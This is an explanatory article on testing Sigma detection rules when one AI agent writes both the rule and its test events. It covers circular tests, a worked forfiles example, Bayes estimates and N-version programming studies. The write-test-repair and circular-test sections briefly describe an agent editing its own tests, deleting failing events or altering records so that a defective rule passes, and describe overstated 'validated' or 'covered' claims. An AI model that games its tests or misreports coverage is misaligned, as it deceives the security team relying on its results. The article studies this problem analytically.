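# Independent testing of detection rules when one AI agent writes both the rule and its tests

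## Detection rules, how they are tested, and what agents now write

In computer security, detection engineering means writing rules that raise an alert when a computer's logs show signs of an attack. Language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and calls software tools to carry it out, have begun to do this work. One agent can now read a published account of an attack, write a rule for it, make up log records that should trigger the rule, and report that the test passed. If the agent has misunderstood the attack, it can write the same mistake into both the rule and the test, so that the test passes even though the rule is wrong.

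### From telemetry to a rule

Telemetry consists of the records that computers, cloud services and security sensors write about what happens on them. A common source on Windows is Sysmon, a monitoring tool that writes a record whenever a program starts. The fields listed in techbrunch's *process creation* include `Image` (the full path of the program file), `CommandLine` (the text that launched it) and `OriginalFileName` (the name the file had before anyone renamed it). Companies gather these records from all their machines into one searchable store, called a security information and event management (SIEM) system, such as Splunk, Elastic or Microsoft Sentinel.

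A detection rule is a stored query or condition that raises an alert when telemetry matches it. The documentation of Velociraptor (2025), a tool for monitoring computers, treats a rule as a binary classification of whether an event deserves further inspection. Since each SIEM has its own query language, many engineers write rules in Sigma, a shared text format that a converter translates for each product. SigmaHQ, the format's main public repository, offers more than 3,000 Sigma rules.

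As *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) points out, whoever turns an attack report into a rule has to work out which logs are available, which fields capture the behaviour, what values to match and how narrowly to match them. Any of these decisions can rest on a false belief.

A short rule from the repository makes this concrete. Rauch and Anhaus (2022), in *Forfiles Command Execution*, look for abuse of `forfiles`, a Windows utility that runs a command on every file whose name fits a pattern. An attacker can use it to start some other program and so get around a list of permitted applications. After the title, authors and references, the working part of the rule opens with the log source:

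```
logsource:
    category: process_creation
    product: windows
```

The rule applies only to records of programs starting on Windows. If a machine does not write such records, the rule will never fire there, whatever the attacker does. Next comes the program:

```
selection_img:
    - Image|endswith: '\forfiles.exe'
    - OriginalFileName: 'forfiles.exe'
```

The dashes mark alternatives, and either one is enough. The first looks at the end of the program's path, so the folder makes no difference. The second catches an attacker who has copied the utility under another name. Then the command line:

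```
selection_cli:
    CommandLine|contains|windash: ' -c '
```

The `-c` option tells `forfiles` which command to run, and the rule wants it with a space on each side. Windows users usually type the option as `/c`, however, and the word `windash` is there to cover that. The log-management vendor ManageEngine has converted Rauch and Anhaus's *Forfiles Command Execution* for its own product, and the converted query spells out five variants: a hyphen, a slash and three longer dashes. Without `windash` the rule would miss the most ordinary spelling of the attack. The last line joins the parts:

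```
condition: all of selection_*
```

The rule fires only when both selections match. It fires on the command `forfiles /p c:\windows\system32 /m notepad.exe /c calc.exe`, which makes the utility open the Windows calculator. It also fires on an administrator's housekeeping script, and the rule's notes list legitimate use by scripts and administrators as a source of false alarms.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

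An alert on an attack is a true positive, an alert on harmless activity is a false positive, and an attack that raises no alert is a false negative. Precision is the share of alerts that are true positives, and recall is the share of attacks that raise an alert.

Suppose the `forfiles` rule raises 50 alerts in a year, of which 8 are attacks, and misses 2 other attacks that use `forfiles`. Its precision is 8/50, or 16%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. An engineer might add exclusions to reduce the 42 false alarms. Elastic's *Command Execution via ForFiles*, for example, ignores several ordinary copy and delete commands, and any command that uses the `/d` option, which selects files by date. If the exclusions remove 30 false alarms but also hide one attack, precision rises to 7/19, about 37%, and recall falls to 7/10, or 70%. These counts are invented, but missing an attack this way is realistic,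 because an attacker who has read the rule can add `/d` to the command.

A team can estimate a rule's precision by investigating its alerts. Recall is much harder to estimate because nobody has a list of the attacks that raised no alert. This is largely why teams test rules on events already known to be malicious or benign.

### Input and oracle

A test consists of an input and a test oracle, the source of the correct answer against which the result is checked. For a detection rule, the input is a set of events and the oracle is the label on each one, "attack" or "benign". A positive test contains an attack and passes if the rule fires, while a negative test contains only benign events and passes if the rule does not fire. A team needs both kinds, because a rule that fires on everything passes every positive test.

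People have to supply those labels. For *CTI-REALM*, a Microsoft benchmark for agents that write detection rules, Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on Linux machines and cloud systems in an isolated environment, collected the telemetry along with ordinary background activity, and wrote down the field patterns that identify each attack. For a clipboard attack, a record counts as malicious if it shows a command shell starting one of three Linux clipboard tools. The benchmark checks every record that an agent's query returns against these patterns to compute precision and recall. This human-written oracle is still approximate, because it would count a harmless user who ran the same tool from a shell as an attacker.

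The input can come from several sources, which differ in how much effort they take and how much evidence they provide. Synthetic telemetry takes little effort, because a person or a program composes the log records without running any attack. Adversary emulation carries out an attacker's actions on a real system, in a controlled setting, so that the system's sensors record them. Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack scripts, includes one that makes `forfiles` open the calculator, and frack113's *Find sigma rule* pairs that script with the rule quoted above.

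Engineers can also reuse recordings of earlier attacks. The project behind Hayabusa, an open-source tool for analysing Windows event logs, keeps sample log files for testing Sigma rules. Live malware can also supply test logs. SigmaHQ lists Joe Sandbox, a service that runs suspicious files in isolation and applies Sigma rules to the resulting behaviour logs. A team's own historical logs hold mostly ordinary activity, so running a new rule on them shows how often it would have fired on a normal working day.

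### The write-test-repair loop

An agent that does the whole job reads a threat report and extracts the attacker's actions. It then looks up which log tables and fields the SIEM holds, drafts a rule, and runs it on test events. If the rule misses an attack or fires on something harmless, the agent edits the rule and reruns it until the results match the labels. An agent that controls the test can also get them to match by editing the test.

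Elastic's *Supercharge Your SOC*, an undated company blog post, shows much of this loop in a commercial product. In its example, attackers used the infrastructure of Notepad++, a text editor, to plant a backdoor. Evidence of the attack was already in Elastic's system, and the user asked a coding agent (Claude Code in the screenshots) for a rule that would catch similar activity involving `notepad++.exe` and a file called `BluetoothService.exe`. The agent therefore started from logs, whereas the loop above starts from a report.

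According to Elastic, the agent traced which process had started which, extracted indicators of the attack and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It then wrote two rules, one to detect a suspicious program started by Notepad++ and the other to detect the executable disguised as a Bluetooth service. The agent ran both at once on what Elastic calls "threat emulation data" and got several hits. After further requests, it wrote a rule that adds up risk scores for each machine and user, and another that fires only when three stages of the attack occur in order. It then limited how often the last rule could alert on the same machine.

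Elastic presents this as built-in validation that speeds up testing and tuning, and that speed matters to a busy team. But the example gives little evidence about the two rules. The post reports hits but doesn't count the harmless events that the rules correctly ignored, so it offers some evidence of recall on one attack but none of precision. It also doesn't make clear whether the emulation data were separate from the records the agent had studied before writing the rules. If they were the same records, hits were close to guaranteed. The post shows no failed test, and therefore no repair.

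Agents do not always follow this loop. Chakraborty and colleagues gave credit to any agent that ran at least two successful queries during a task, a low standard for checking one's work. The three Claude models met this standard in 86 to 92% of tasks, and GPT-4.1 in 2%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score in the benchmark, 0.637 out of 1. This score combines the quality of the final rule with credit for sensible steps along the way. Averaged over all sixteen model configurations, the score was 0.585 on Linux tasks and 0.282 on cloud attacks, whose traces are spread across several kinds of log.

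A rule described as "validated" has not always been tried on an attack. Elastic's *From plain English to production rule* describes a feature that turns an analyst's description into a finished rule. Elastic promises that the query will run, and the feature offers a preview of the rule's results on the customer's live data. A query that runs can still be a poor detection rule. In *AVDA*, Bulut, DePaolis and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft had models up to GPT-5.1 write 5,796 rules for threats that 92 of the company's production rules already covered, and asked another model to compare each result with the human-written original. The judge passed 95.9% of the generated rules on syntax, but found the correct tables and fields in only 17.6% and exclusions at least as strong as the original's in only 8.9%. These results are not failure rates, because nobody executed the generated rules, most runs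 had no means of looking up the log format, and a rule can differ from the original and still work. They do suggest that models find syntax easy and make most of their errors in assumptions about logs and normal activity.

Some systems have language models review a rule instead of testing it on events. The AutoSigma pipeline in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) has two language models repeatedly check a draft rule for correct syntax and for agreement with the threat report. This check uses a model's opinion of the report in place of a label.

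### Where agents get their tests

*AI Detection Engineering*, an undated article by Panther, another SIEM vendor, recommends that AI "generate positive and negative test cases directly from rule logic". For the `forfiles` rule, an agent following this advice would read the two selections and write one event containing `forfiles.exe` and `-c`, labelled "attack", and another without `-c`, labelled "benign". Both tests pass if the rule works as written. They help catch typing errors and later edits that break the rule, but they may be circular, meaning that they pass because the rule and the tests rest on the same assumptions.

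Panther's article warns that generated rules can look valid but contain wrong assumptions about attackers or the meaning of log fields, and that these errors may surface only in a real incident. It lists the wrong log source and the wrong event number among the common failures. Panther therefore also tests rules against events designed to evade them, and replays historical production logs to see how many alerts the rules would have raised. A person approves each rule before deployment. Panther says this division of labour shifts human effort from writing tests to validating them.

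Google instead derives the test from the threat report. Google Cloud's *Use event simulation for detection coverage evaluation* describes an event simulation feature that breaks the text of a report into "Threat Detection Opportunities", which are structured descriptions of single attacker behaviours. Google compares each one to a unit test. A tool then writes log events to fit each description. In the documentation's sample event, a user named `victim_user` launches PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, with a script called `dump.ps1`. The events carry a simulation tag and pass through the customer's live processing pipeline, so a run also checks that the pipeline handles them properly.

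The customer's existing rules then run on these events. Google Cloud's *Use the Detection Engineering Agent* says that a behaviour no rule catches counts as a gap, and that the agent drafts a new rule for it, which a person approves or rejects. Jon Ramsey, who heads Google Cloud Security, described a more automatic process to SecurityBrief UK, in which the agent generates the missing rules, adds them to the system and then produces synthetic logs to confirm that they are active. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* recommends the evaluation tool for checking a new draft against synthetic data, and says the tool can "prove coverage" before and after deployment.

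When the tool checks a new draft in this way, the rule and its test events both come from one model-written description of the attack. If that description names the wrong program, or puts the telltale string in a field that real logs leave empty, the draft will still match the events. Panther's generated unit tests are even less independent, because they come from the rule itself. In both cases, the security team sees that all tests pass. How much can the team learn from that result about detecting real attacks, when one agent wrote the rule, the events and the labels?

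## Tests that restate the rule

Whether an agent's own tests catch its mistake depends on the kind of mistake. If it wrote the rule incorrectly, for example by joining two conditions with "and" instead of "or", its test events may well expose the error, because the rule won't do what the agent intended. But if the agent believed something false about the attack or the logs, it will have based the test events on the same belief, and the rule will match them.

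### What makes a test circular

A test is circular if its input or expected answer comes from the same assumptions as the rule, so that it passes even when those assumptions are false. One can check for this by asking whether the result would change if one of the assumptions were false. For example, the agent may assume that a certain log field holds a program's bare name. If the agent composes the test event itself, the field will contain the bare name regardless of what the logging tool writes there, so the result cannot change and the test is circular with respect to that assumption. An event recorded on a real machine would contain the value the tool actually writes, so the rule would fail on it if the assumption were wrong.

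This check applies to one assumption at a time. A test can be circular about a field's format and still give good evidence that the author combined the conditions correctly.

One way a circular test can arise is when an agent derives the test event from the finished rule, as Panther advises. The *Detection Engineering AI Maturity Framework*, one practitioner's open-source proposal for grading how security teams use AI, warns against this. Its page *Detection Testing & Validation* lists "test-as-rule-restatement" as an anti-pattern because a test that repeats the rule's condition in another form "tests itself, not the detection".

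An agent may also use one description of the attack to write the rule and the test event separately, as can happen with Google's event simulation. *Spec, Code, Tests, One Author*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes the equivalent problem in ordinary software. When one model writes the requirements, the code and the tests, a pass shows that the three are consistent with each other, but not that the code works.

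A weak test contains too few cases, which is a different fault from circularity. Suppose a team runs `forfiles` once on a real machine with the `/c` option and checks that the rule fires on the resulting record. The record could have shown that the rule was wrong about the field format, so the test isn't circular in that respect. It gives no evidence about commands typed with a hyphen, but the team can fix that by recording more commands. Adding events to a circular test does not help if the same author writes them from the same belief.

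A wrong test has a mistaken expected answer and fails good rules. If someone labels as "attack" a `forfiles` command that only lists old log files, a sound rule won't fire and the test will report a failure, which gives someone a reason to investigate. According to tianpan.co, wrong tests are the lesser danger because they tend to look strange in review or break on the first real input. The wrong label is harder to notice when the rule's author shares the mistake, because the rule then fires on the harmless command and the test passes.

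A gamed test is one that someone has altered so that it passes. An agent might delete a failing event, or edit a recorded one until the rule matches it. The agent has then removed evidence of a defect, but comparing the test file with its earlier version would reveal the change. A circular test can pass on its first run without being altered, so a search for tampering will not find it.

### A worked example

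This example is constructed. An agent reads a report about attackers who use `forfiles` to start other programs, and writes this rule:

```
logsource:
    category: process_creation
    product: windows
detection:
    selection:
        Image: 'forfiles.exe'
        CommandLine|contains: ' /c '
    condition: selection
```

The `contains` after `CommandLine` means that the text may appear anywhere in the field. `Image` has no such modifier, so the whole value must equal `forfiles.exe`. The agent then composes two test events:

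```
- label: attack
  Image: 'forfiles.exe'
  CommandLine: 'forfiles.exe /p c:\windows\system32 /m notepad.exe /c calc.exe'

- label: benign
  Image: 'notepad.exe'
  CommandLine: 'notepad.exe report.txt'
```

The rule fires on the first event and stays silent on the second. The agent reports that both tests passed, which is true.

Someone has run the same attack command on a real machine. A post on the community site of NetWitness, a security vendor, reproduces the record that Sysmon wrote on a Windows 7 test computer in August 2017. The field that matters most is:

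```
Image: C:\Windows\System32\forfiles.exe
```

The `CommandLine` field holds the same command as the agent's event, but starts with the utility's full path instead of the bare name.

The command line contains ` /c `, so that part of the rule matches. The other part does not match, because the `Image` field holds the full path, which does not equal `forfiles.exe`. The rule needs both parts to match, so it raises no alert. It would miss every ordinary run of the utility, so its recall on this attack is zero.

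Microsoft's documentation indirectly supports this reading of the field. In *Sysmon v15.15*, Russinovich and Garnier (2024) explain that administrators can filter what Sysmon records. The default filter requires two values to be equal, but a special filter called `image` also accepts a program's name alone. In their example, `lsass.exe` matches `c:\windows\system32\lsass.exe`. Sysmon would hardly need that filter if the field held only the name. JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, explicitly describes `Image` as the path to the executable file.

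The smallest correction changes one line:

```
Image|endswith: '\forfiles.exe'
```

Rauch and Anhaus use this condition. Without the backslash, the rule would also match a program called `notforfiles.exe`. Their alternative condition, on `OriginalFileName`, would not have helped because the 2017 record has no such field.

The corrected rule fails the agent's positive test because the event the agent composed contains `forfiles.exe` with no backslash before it, so `endswith: '\forfiles.exe'` does not match. The test was circular: it repeated the original rule's error, and it is therefore wrong for the corrected rule. An agent told to edit the rule until all tests pass could undo the correction, and a team that keeps the test would see a failure each time someone tried to repair the rule.

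This mistake is easy to make because the bare name is the right value in other products. Elastic matches `forfiles.exe` in the `process.name` field, and the rule at the end of the NetWitness post matches it in `filename`. The conversion table in eqllib's *Microsoft Sysmon* derives both `process_name` and `process_path` from `Image`, using only the last part of the path for the name. An agent that has seen many rules like these could use the bare name in a rule for Sysmon's `Image` field.

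In a real log, the agent's "attack" event would even look odd for an unrelated reason, its lack of a full process path. The Sigma rule in RuleHound's *Execution Of Non-Existing File* treats a missing path as suspicious in itself, since it may mean that an attacker is hiding the process.

### Four beliefs that a rule and its test can share

The `forfiles` rule had the right field name but the wrong format, and rule authors sometimes get the name wrong too. In *How to Avoid Frequent Sigma Mistakes*, which advises people who submit rules to SOC Prime, a rule distributor, Bayrachny gives the example of a rule that searches a field called `Command` instead of `CommandLine`, Sigma's name for it. An agent that believed the field was called `Command` would use that name in the test event as well, so the rule would fire.

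Sigma does little to prevent this. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024) points out that a rule can name a field that no event contains, with no warning that the rule will fail to match. Velociraptor's converter flags any field in a rule that is missing from a list of known fields. That check would catch `Command` but not the constructed rule, because `Image` is a real field and only the expected value is wrong.

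Another common assumption is that the attack always takes the form the author knows. PsExec is a Microsoft tool for running programs on other computers, which both administrators and attackers use. It normally installs a service called `PSEXESVC`, and Velociraptor discusses a rule that looks for that name. PsExec's `-r` option lets the user choose a different name. An agent that doesn't know about `-r` will write test events with the default name, and the rule will pass however many of these tests the agent writes.

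In this case every test event is realistic, but the agent wrongly assumes that the tests cover every realistic event. tianpan.co describes such gaps as the main danger of having a single author. Its example is a refund to a customer whose billing currency has changed since the purchase. The requirements, the code and the tests all omit this case, so no test fails.

Testing a rule on real telemetry is still circular if the author wrote the rule from the same records. Bayrachny notes that rule writers often copy details from malware sandboxes, the isolated systems in which analysts run suspicious files. One such rule looks for a program at `\users\admin\appdata\roaming\malware.exe`, which works only where the user is called "admin". The rule will fire on a replay of the sandbox log, which is a genuine attack record, but the test can't show that the rule fails for other user names because the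 log contains the same name as the rule.

An author may also assume that the computer records the event at all. Windows can log the start of a program as event 4688 in its Security log. According to Velociraptor, that event includes the command line only if an administrator has turned on a particular policy. If the policy is off, a rule that searches the command line in those events can't match anything. Similarly, Sysmon doesn't record network connections by default because there are so many of them, according to Microsoft's *Understanding Sysmon events*.

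Sometimes no setting would help. Bayrachny describes a rule that looks for the command that launches an attack tool called Bad Blood. The attacker types that command on their own computer, so it never appears in the victim's logs. In all these cases, a test that uses a composed event misses the problem, because the event exists whether or not a real machine would have logged it.

The remaining belief is about ordinary activity. Windows starts a program called `werfault.exe` when another program crashes, so it can appear in a sandbox report next to the malware's files. One of Bayrachny's faulty rules lists it alongside three malicious file names. A positive test built from the report passes because the sandbox recorded `werfault.exe` during the attack. On a company's computers, the rule would also fire on harmless crashes.

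### When the harmless events are invented too

Negative tests should catch that kind of error. The maturity framework's *Detection Testing & Validation* warns against checking that a rule fires on an attack without measuring how often it fires on harmless data. But a negative test can also be circular if the agent invents the harmless events.

Take the corrected `forfiles` rule, and suppose the agent believes that administrators use the utility only to list files. It composes the event `forfiles /p D:\logs /m *.log` and labels it "benign". The command has no `/c` option, so the rule stays silent and the test passes. Now suppose that a company has 200 servers, each of which deletes its old logs every night with this command:

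```
forfiles /p D:\logs /m *.log /c "cmd /c del @file"
```

The rule raises 200 false alarms a night. The negative test could not have revealed this problem, because the agent relied on the same false idea of what administrators do when it wrote the rule and when it chose the test's harmless event.

Elastic's rule would not flag this cleanup command, since it excludes commands that begin `cmd /c del @`. It also excludes everything that runs under SYSTEM, the account that Windows uses for many of its own services. Whoever wrote these exclusions had to know how `forfiles` is ordinarily used. However, the SYSTEM exclusion also lets an attacker who has gained control of that account use `forfiles` without triggering the rule.

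Exclusions can also rest on a false assumption about which fields are logged. In SigmaHQ's collection, Velociraptor found a rule against code injection that excludes some normal behaviour of `winlogon.exe`, the Windows login program. The exclusion relies on two fields that Sysmon does not record, `TargetParentImage` and `TargetParentProcessId`. Velociraptor concludes that the rule will generally not work on a standard installation. But because the missing fields belong to an exclusion, it is more likely that the exclusion never applies and the rule raises extra false alarms. An agent testing such a rule could write a harmless event that contains both fields, and the exclusion would appear to work.

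The framework calls reliance on made-up logs "synthetic-only telemetry". It describes tests that pass on generated log lines "but never see real noise", and treats predictions of false alarms as meaningless without realistic data. Panther's examples of what such tests miss include scheduled jobs, automation accounts and regular software updates. Neither source offers measurements, but the nightly cleanup command is exactly this sort of activity.

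Both warnings are mainly about false alarms. Real logs of ordinary activity help with those, but not with a rule that can never fire. If a team ran the original `forfiles` rule on a year of its own logs, it would get no alerts. It might take this for excellent precision, although precision is undefined when there are no alerts. Only a record of the attack itself, in the format the company's systems actually produce, could expose the false belief about `Image`.

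### What circular tests are good for

Circular tests take very little effort to write, run in seconds, and don't require anyone to attack a computer. They are also good at finding errors in the rule's text rather than in the author's beliefs. For example, a query with a syntax error will not run on any event, composed or real.

They find errors of logic as well. Suppose an agent wants to catch `forfiles` either by its path or by its original name, and writes:

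```
selection_img:
    Image|endswith: '\forfiles.exe'
    OriginalFileName: 'forfiles.exe'
```

Sigma requires an event to match all of these lines, because the agent left out the dashes that would make them alternatives. The rule therefore misses a copy that an attacker has renamed `ff.exe`. If the agent composes an event for a renamed copy, the test will fail and reveal the mistake. The test works even though the event and the rule come from the same idea of the attack, because the idea was sound and the agent's mistake was in expressing it. *Detection Authoring*, the framework's page on writing rules, gives this kind of error as an example of "plausible-but-wrong logic" and says that tests catch it and visual inspection does not.

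Some rules contradict themselves, and any positive test will expose the contradiction. One of Bayrachny's example rules is meant to detect three Windows tools running on the same computer within a short time. As written, it requires the program path in a single record to end in `net.exe`, `wmic.exe` and `nltest.exe` at once. No event can meet that condition, so the rule's author cannot write one that makes the rule fire.

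Saved tests are useful again when someone edits the rule. An engineer who adds an exclusion to reduce false alarms can rerun them to see whether the rule still fires on the original attack event. They don't catch failures caused by changes in the logs, however. If the company installs a new log collector that renames the `CommandLine` field, the saved event will still have the old name and the test will still pass, even if the rule has stopped working on live data.

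A composed event also lets a reviewer examine the author's beliefs about what real events look like. Anyone who knows Sysmon could see that `Image: 'forfiles.exe'` in the constructed test is missing the path. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the event with a real record, because checking it against the rule will only confirm that the two agree.

A team that has run only circular tests can claim that the rule is valid, fires on the attack events its author described, and stays silent on the harmless events its author described. For the constructed rule, an accurate entry in the team's records would be, "Fires on 1 of 1 composed attack events and on 0 of 1 composed harmless events. Not yet compared with recorded telemetry." The entry should not give a figure for precision or recall, because the team has not observed a real attack or a normal working day. It also should not list the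 attack as covered, because the chance that the rule is defective depends largely on how often the agent's assumptions are false, and these tests did not check those assumptions.

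## How much a passing test proves

After a test passes, a team can calculate how likely the detection rule is to be defective using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The calculation requires three quantities: the share of rules that are defective before testing, the share of good rules that pass, and the share of defective rules that pass. The numbers in the next two subsections are invented to show how the calculation works.

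### From a pass to a probability

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 rules, 300 of which are defective, and someone who doesn't share the agent's assumptions tests them all. Every good rule passes, but so do 20% of the defective ones. So 700 good rules and 60 defective ones pass, and the chance that a passing rule is defective is 60/760, or about 8%.

Now suppose the agent writes the tests itself. Of the 300 defective rules, 240 (80%) rest on an assumption that the agent also built into the test, so they always pass. The other 60 contain slips such as a misplaced "or", and 12 of them (20%) pass. This time 700 good rules and 252 defective ones pass, so the chance that a passing rule is defective is 252/952, or about 26%, only slightly lower than the 30% before testing.

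The general formula is:

```
chance of a defect after a pass = d × m / (1 − d + d × m)
```

Here `d` is the share of rules that are defective, and `m` is the share of defective rules that pass. In the example, `m` is 0.2 for the independent tests and 0.84 for the agent's own tests. If every defective rule passes, `m` is 1 and the chance of a defect after a pass is still `d`.

The formula assumes that good rules always pass. This is reasonable when an author with correct beliefs writes both the rule and the test, but it may not hold after a repair. For example, the corrected `forfiles` rule failed the agent's old test. If only 90% of good rules passed the agent's tests, a pass would be even weaker evidence, and the chance that a passing rule is defective would be about 29%.

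### More tests from the same author

Suppose the agent writes a second test for each rule, and this one also passes 20% of the slips that got through the first. On average, between two and three of the 60 slips get through both tests. All 240 rules with a shared assumption also pass, because the second test contains the same assumption. The chance that a passing rule has a defect falls from 26.5% to 25.7%. More tests of this kind would eliminate the remaining slips, but the chance would never fall below 240/940, or 25.5%.

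The limit depends on what share of the defects rest on a shared assumption:

| Defects resting on a shared assumption | Chance of a defect after 1 test | After 3 tests | Limit with unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 20% | 13.4% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| 50% | 20.5% | 17.8% | 17.6% |
| 80% | 26.5% | 25.6% | 25.5% |

Even if only 20% of defects are of this kind, an unlimited number of the agent's own tests would reduce the chance of a defect no more than one independent test would. If 80% are, a report of "50 of 50 tests passed" should reassure the team barely more than "1 of 1 passed". If a rule that had passed all the agent's tests also passed one independent test, the chance that it has a defect would fall from 25.5% to 6.4%.

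The calculation discards rules that fail, but an agent in a write-test-repair loop would try to fix them. If it fixed all 60 slips perfectly, all 1,000 rules would pass and 240 of them, or 24%, would still be defective.

The limit applies only while every new test repeats the assumption. An agent that looked at a real log record before writing its tenth test might discover the mistake.

### Separate authors and hard inputs

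Two people can make the same mistake without speaking to each other, so a test written by someone else can still miss an error in the rule. Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s because of N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The technique works best if the versions fail independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input does not make another's more likely.

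Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely even when the teams have no contact. Their model allows some inputs to be harder than others. For each input `x`, let `θ(x)` be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. Now pick two programmers at random. On input `x` each of their programs fails with probability `θ(x)`, so both fail with probability `θ(x)²`. The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of `θ(x)²` across the inputs that occur in use. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, which gives:

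```
P(both fail) = p² + σ²
```

Here `p` is the average failure rate and `σ²` is the variance of `θ(x)`, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. Independent failures would give `p²` alone, which requires `σ²` to be zero, meaning every input is equally hard.

Suppose each input makes 10% of programs fail. Two programs then fail together on 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of inputs. Now suppose a fifth of inputs each make half of all programs fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is still 10%, but the two programs now fail together on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, of inputs. The extra four percentage points are the variance of the failure rate across inputs. When one program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

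A false pass in detection testing is a joint failure of this kind. The inputs are log events, and the rule and the test author's expected answer take the place of the two programs. If both are wrong about the same event, they agree and the test passes. With separate authors and the uneven difficulty just described, this would happen on 5% of events. If one author wrote both and repeated every mistake from the rule in the test, it would happen on 10%, the rate at which the rule is wrong.

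The model therefore supports using a separate author, but it doesn't justify treating agreement as proof. It describes an average over many pairs of authors, so a particular pair may do better or worse. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied similar reasoning to different ways of finding faults in a single program, which is closer to the case of one rule with several tests.

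Eckhardt and Lee calculated how much the independence assumption can overstate reliability. They had no data on real programmers, so they made up a plausible spread of difficulty across inputs, in which an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs reduced failures about a hundredfold, whereas independence would have predicted more than a hundred-thousandfold. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen programs instead of the five that independence would predict. Adding programs can even make matters worse, because if 60% of programmers get a certain input wrong, a larger vote is more likely to settle on the wrong answer.

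### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the classic test of whether separate authors make mistakes independently, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked alone, were told not to discuss the project with each other, and received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs.

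Each finished program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that a common set would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The experiment included 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. The researchers then ran all of them on one million random inputs. They compared the 241 output values from each run with those of a reference program that had already undergone several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

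Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave a correct result on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 as the expected number of shared-failure inputs if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

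Some shared mistakes were easy to understand. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor grasp of geometry rather than the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment. Every common fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so local teaching cannot easily explain them.

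The published counts also show how useful a second author can be. The 27 programs failed 18,962 times in total, and in about 20% of those cases at least one other program failed on the same input. Any particular other program failed on the same input only about 2% of the time. That is far above the rate of less than 0.1% expected if the programs failed independently, but it still means that comparing one program with a single other would have exposed roughly 98% of its failures on average. This estimate is rough because one bad program produced half of all the failures.

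### What the result means

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and his former students strongly criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the study a small class project with casual programming methods and too little testing, and argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

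Knight and Leveson answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count, because two different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA researchers had tested for statistical independence. A NASA study of twenty programs did test for it and rejected independence too. Knight and Leveson also defended the quality of their programs, which they said failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, far less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

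On the narrow question, Knight and Leveson have the better case. They claimed only that independence failed for this one problem, and they said the result might not extend to others. They concluded that N-version programming may improve reliability less than the independence model predicts, not that it is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence of some improvement over a single version but no agreement about its size. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found that the agents' programs also fail together more often than chance predicts.

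In their reply, Knight and Leveson also doubted critics' suggestion that systematic testing would remove the related faults, because people who construct test data probably make the same errors as the programmers. They cited a study of eight programs by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind the correlated failures. They conceded that nobody had data showing how testing affects such faults in general. If their suspicion is right, a disproportionate number of the faults that survive testing will be shared ones, and a rule that has passed many tests may still be wrong where the next test author would be wrong too.

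### Why coverage and mutation scores miss the problem

Teams often grade a set of tests before trusting it. One common grade is code coverage, the share of a program that runs during the tests. For a detection rule, this could mean the share of its conditions that are true for at least one test event and false for at least one other. Mutation testing is more demanding. A tool makes small changes to the rule and reruns the tests after each one. The mutation score is the share of changes that cause at least one test to fail.

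Both methods can give a circular test full marks. Suppose a company has an emergency administrator account, and an agent writes a rule to catch failed attempts to sign in to it:

```
selection:
    account: 'emergency-admin'
    result: 'failed'
condition: selection
```

In this invented case, the sign-in service actually writes `denied` when it rejects a password. The agent believes that it writes `failed`, and composes three test events:

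```
- label: attack
  account: 'emergency-admin'
  result: 'failed'

- label: benign
  account: 'emergency-admin'
  result: 'success'

- label: benign
  account: 'alice'
  result: 'failed'
```

All three tests pass. Each condition is true for some events and false for others, so coverage is 100%. A mutation tool might then try four changes:

| Change to the rule | What happens in the tests |
|---|---|
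| Remove the `account` condition | The rule fires on Alice's harmless event, so a test fails |
| Remove the `result` condition | The rule fires on the harmless successful sign-in, so a test fails |
| Require either condition instead of both | The rule fires on both harmless events, so two tests fail |
| Replace `failed` with `denied` | The rule misses the attack event, so a test fails |

The tests detect all four changes, for a mutation score of 100%. But the last change is the correction the rule needs. The tool treats the original rule as correct, so it counts a success when the tests reject the only working version.

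Mutation testing is still useful for finding weak tests. If the agent had left out Alice's event, the tests would have missed the removal of the `account` condition, and the score would have fallen to 75%. In the earlier Bayes example, tests improved this way would catch more of the 60 slips but none of the 240 defects that rest on a shared assumption. Even if they caught every slip, a rule that passed would still have a 25.5% chance of being defective.

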